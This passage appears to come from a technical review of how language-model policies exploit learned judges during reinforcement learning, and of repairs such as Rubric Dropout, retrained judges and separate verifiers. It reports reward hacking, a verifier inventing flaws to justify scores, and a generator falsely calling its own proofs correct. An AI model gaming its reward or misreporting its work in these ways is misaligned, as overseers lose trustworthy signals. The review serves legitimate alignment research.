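Let w_k be the weight of criterion k, and δ_k the difference between an answer's verdict on it and the group's average verdict. If each criterion is dropped with probability f, the answer's lead over its group, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, has

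$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

Suppose two answers each lead by 4 points, one through a single criterion worth 4 and the other through four criteria worth 1 each. When half the criteria are dropped at random, both lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation of the lead is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. Dropout therefore makes the signal noisier for an answer that depends on one criterion, which may make a trick aimed at that criterion harder to learn. The researchers offer this explanation as an unproven intuition.

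The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter policy. The last two columns are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Questions | Criteria dropped | Claude's highest score | Claude's score late in training | GPT-4o-mini's lead over Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.3 points |
| Medical | About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 38.7 points |
| Medical | About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 38.4 points |
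| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.2 points |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% | 29.9 points |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5 points |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science questions, Claude's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The advantage lasted in longer runs of two passes over the training data. The researchers ran each setting only once, and the benefit varied with model size. For a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on medical questions, dropping half the criteria didn't improve results late in training. With the larger policy, dropping 60% was slightly worse than dropping none.

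Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raised Claude's scores further at every model size. The opposite strategy, which gives more weight to the criteria on which answers differ most, lowered the late medical score to 27.0%.

Dropout is less likely to help with a bias that affects every criterion. If the judge is more lenient towards long answers whatever it is checking, any subset of its verdicts will have the same bias.

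### Where a retrained judge gets its labels

Retraining lets a judge learn about new kinds of answers, but it requires new labels. Three methods that retrain a separate judge all base these labels on information other than the judge's own verdicts.

The standard training formula for reward models shows why. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(J(y^+) - J(y^-)\big)$$

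where J is the judge's score. Suppose the judge gives a padded answer 2 and a better, shorter answer 1. If the judge's own scores determine the label, the padded answer becomes y⁺. The difference is then 1, and the update widens it with a weight of 0.27. If an outside source prefers the shorter answer, the difference is −1, and the update pushes the other way with a weight of 0.73. Labels from the judge itself can therefore strengthen a mistaken preference, but they give the judge no reason to reverse it.

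Meta-Rewarding showed a similar effect in a shared loop, where the model's bias towards high scores grew after it trained on its own choices. Separate weights would not prevent this, because the formula doesn't depend on which model wrote the answers.

**Labels from an answer key.** Hong and colleagues give their reward model the question, the policy's answer and a reference answer. At each step, they train the policy on the reward model's scores, then train the reward model on new pairs of answers. The preferred answer in each pair is one that the policy wrote and a rule-based program marked correct. An assistant model makes the rejected answer by rewriting the preferred one to reach a wrong result, and tries again if the program doesn't mark the new version wrong.

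They don't use the policy's rejected answers as negative examples because the program is reliable only when it accepts an answer. In a test on mathematics, 96% of the answers it accepted were right, but so were 28% of those it rejected. It often rejected these correct answers because it couldn't read their format. Using its rejections as labels would have taught the reward model to penalise correct answers in unusual formats.

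The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Policy | Before training | Fixed reward model | Updated reward model | Rule-based program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 54.93% | 38.91% | 58.02% | 57.48% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.50% | 24.80% | 42.69% | 42.19% |

Updating the reward model turned a large loss into a gain for both policies. The model's accuracy on an outside benchmark stayed close to 89.7%, so the updates probably helped by correcting weaknesses that this policy was exploiting rather than by making the judge better in general. But the program that supplied the labels did almost as well when it set the rewards directly. The experiment therefore strongly supports updating a learned judge, but provides only weak evidence that one is needed when an answer key is available.

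**Labels filtered by outcomes.** An answer key is of more limited use when the judge scores something other than the final answer. *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained policies to quote evidence from long documents before answering questions about them. A separate judge scored the quotations from 1 to 5. The reward was based 30% on evidence, 60% on the correctness of the answer and 10% on the required format.

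The judge was retrained every 20 steps on only those of its recent verdicts that fitted the outcome. The training set kept high scores for evidence that led to a right answer and low scores for evidence that led to a wrong one. Because the judge produced these labels itself, the only outside information came from checking them against the outcome.

The policy's accuracy levelled off after about 50 steps with a fixed judge but kept rising with the retrained judge. Over 60 steps, the retrained judge's accuracy at picking the best of six sets of evidence rose from 69% to 74%. Across eight tests, a Qwen3 policy with 30 billion parameters scored 58.0% before training, 59.2% after training on correct answers alone and 63.1% with the full method.

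The filter is weak in the cases that the evidence score should catch, such as when the policy quotes an irrelevant passage but guesses the right answer. If the judge correctly gives the evidence a low score, the filter discards the verdict because it doesn't fit the outcome, but it keeps a mistaken high score as a training example. Such guesses may be uncommon. When people checked correctly answered questions, the quoted evidence fully supported the answer in 97.3% of cases, compared with 92.6% for a policy trained on answers alone.

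**Labels from how an answer was made.** J-Zero needs no answer key during its rounds. Chu and colleagues instead label answers by the model or procedure that produced them. They avoid using the judge's own scores as labels because these could reinforce its biases.

The labels come from differences in role and from the splitting of tasks. Removing each source in turn shows that both contribute to the advantage over a fixed judge.

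| Judge | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| Retrained, without pairs from splitting tasks | 53.20 | 18.71 |
| Retrained, without pairs from differences in role | 53.68 | 19.55 |
| Retrained with both | 54.38 | 20.81 |

Independent labels can still be wrong. If Claude's verdicts on the first round's labels were right, 100 pairs from splitting tasks would contain 58 more wrong labels than right ones, while 100 role-based pairs would contain 76 more right labels than wrong ones. With equal numbers of each kind and equal weight per pair, the first round would still train the judge toward correct verdicts, but only weakly. The labels from splitting tasks improved in later rounds, and leaving those pairs out did more harm overall than leaving out the role-based pairs.

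None of the three studies compared its method with a separate judge retrained on its own unfiltered verdicts. The case for the rule therefore rests on the training formula and on failures in shared loops.

### How large systems arrange the two roles

Technical reports from Chinese developers describe arrangements that often share weights between policy and judge, while using outside information to train the judge.

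Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model that compares pairs of its own answers on subjective tasks such as creative writing. Before reinforcement learning, the developers trained it as a critic on open and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, they kept updating the critic with the policy's attempts at tasks with checkable results, intending this to carry over to judgements that can't be checked in that way. The critic also applies written criteria, some of which are meant to prevent reward hacking. *Kimi K2* does not specify whether the critic and the policy share one set of weights throughout.

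For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops the conventional reward model and uses the policy network itself as the judge. Reinforcement learning trains the network to answer and to judge at the same time, using written criteria and a small, varied set of human annotations. The developers report robust scoring and better performance, but they report no comparison with a separate judge.

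*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) keeps the roles of judge and generator further apart. It trains a verifier to score written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, then uses the verifier to train a proof generator. The generator starts from the verifier's weights in each iteration. From the second iteration, the verifier starts from a model that can both verify and generate proofs. The two models therefore share an origin, but they are trained in separate phases.

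Mathematical experts scored the first proofs, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its scores came to theirs. But the verifier could give a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws. To close this loophole, the developers had experts rate the verifier's explanations too, and trained a second model to do the same. With the second model's ratings in the reward, its average rating of the explanations rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

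Shao and colleagues also found that the generator tended to call its own proofs correct when the verifier could easily find flaws in them. They therefore trained it to assess each proof it wrote, with the reward

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{assessment}}$$

as long as the format is correct. If a proof deserves 0 and the generator claims that it is perfect, the total is 0. If it admits the failure and explains the flaws accurately, it earns 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns the full 1. The verifier sets both parts of the reward, so honesty here means agreement with the verifier.

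The last two iterations put the rule about labels under strain. The developers replaced the experts with an automatic procedure:

1. The verifier analyses each proof many times.
2. Further checks test whether the flaws it reports are real, and a majority decides.
3. If enough analyses that give the lowest score survive these checks, the proof receives that score.
4. If no reported flaw survives, the proof receives a 1. Unclear cases are discarded or go to experts.

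Labels then came from models that had learned to judge in the same system. Repeated analysis can still catch flaws that a single analysis misses. If the verifier detects a flaw on 20% of attempts, 16 independent attempts will detect it at least once 97% of the time. Confirming a reported flaw is also easier than finding it. But if the verifier never detects an answer's only flaw, that answer will receive a perfect score however many times it is checked, and the next verifier will learn from that label. In quality checks, the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, so such cases may have been rare over two iterations.

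The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, with experts checking the proofs. These results show that the arrangement can work at scale, but not how much of the success came from keeping the verifier and generator in separate phases.

### What the repairs cost

The methods require different resources, and no experiment compares them on the same task.

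| Repair | Models besides the policy | Judge calls | Outside labels during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | A smaller frozen judge; the critic shares the policy's weights | Eight per solution | None |
| Rubric Dropout | A fixed judge, run through a paid service | One per answer, the same as without dropout | None beyond the written criteria |
| Hong and colleagues | A 1.5-billion-parameter reward model and an assistant | One score per answer | Reference answers |
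| J-Zero | An 8-billion-parameter reward model and a second 4-billion-parameter model that writes tasks | One score per answer | None |
| Guan and colleagues | A 30-billion-parameter judge | One per group of six answers, plus a check of each final answer | Reference answers |

An 8-billion-parameter judge takes about 16 gigabytes of memory, and retraining it takes several times more. J-Zero retrains its judge in a separate phase, so the policy's training state doesn't have to be in memory at the same time. Debate avoids a third model by using the policy as the critic, though Kenton and colleagues note that learning one role may then interfere with learning the other. Giving the two roles separate weights would double the memory they need.

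Retraining the judge can take little computation. Guan and colleagues report that it took about 2 GPU hours, compared with 72 for training their 30-billion-parameter policy. J-Zero spends 8 of the 28 training steps in each round on the judge and must also generate the extra answers for the judge's training pairs.

With debate, accuracy peaked later in training than without a critic, because only half of each batch trains the solver and the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable. Each solution also needs a critique before the judge can vote. Debate therefore looks inefficient in a short run but better in a long one, where the policy without a critic loses accuracy.

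Rubric Dropout adds almost nothing to the cost of training, but checking whether it works raises the cost. Claude costs 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, so Yang and colleagues used it only for periodic tests. Without those tests, a developer would have seen the training reward stay at about 95% or higher on science questions with or without dropout, and would have missed the 7-point difference in Claude's scores.
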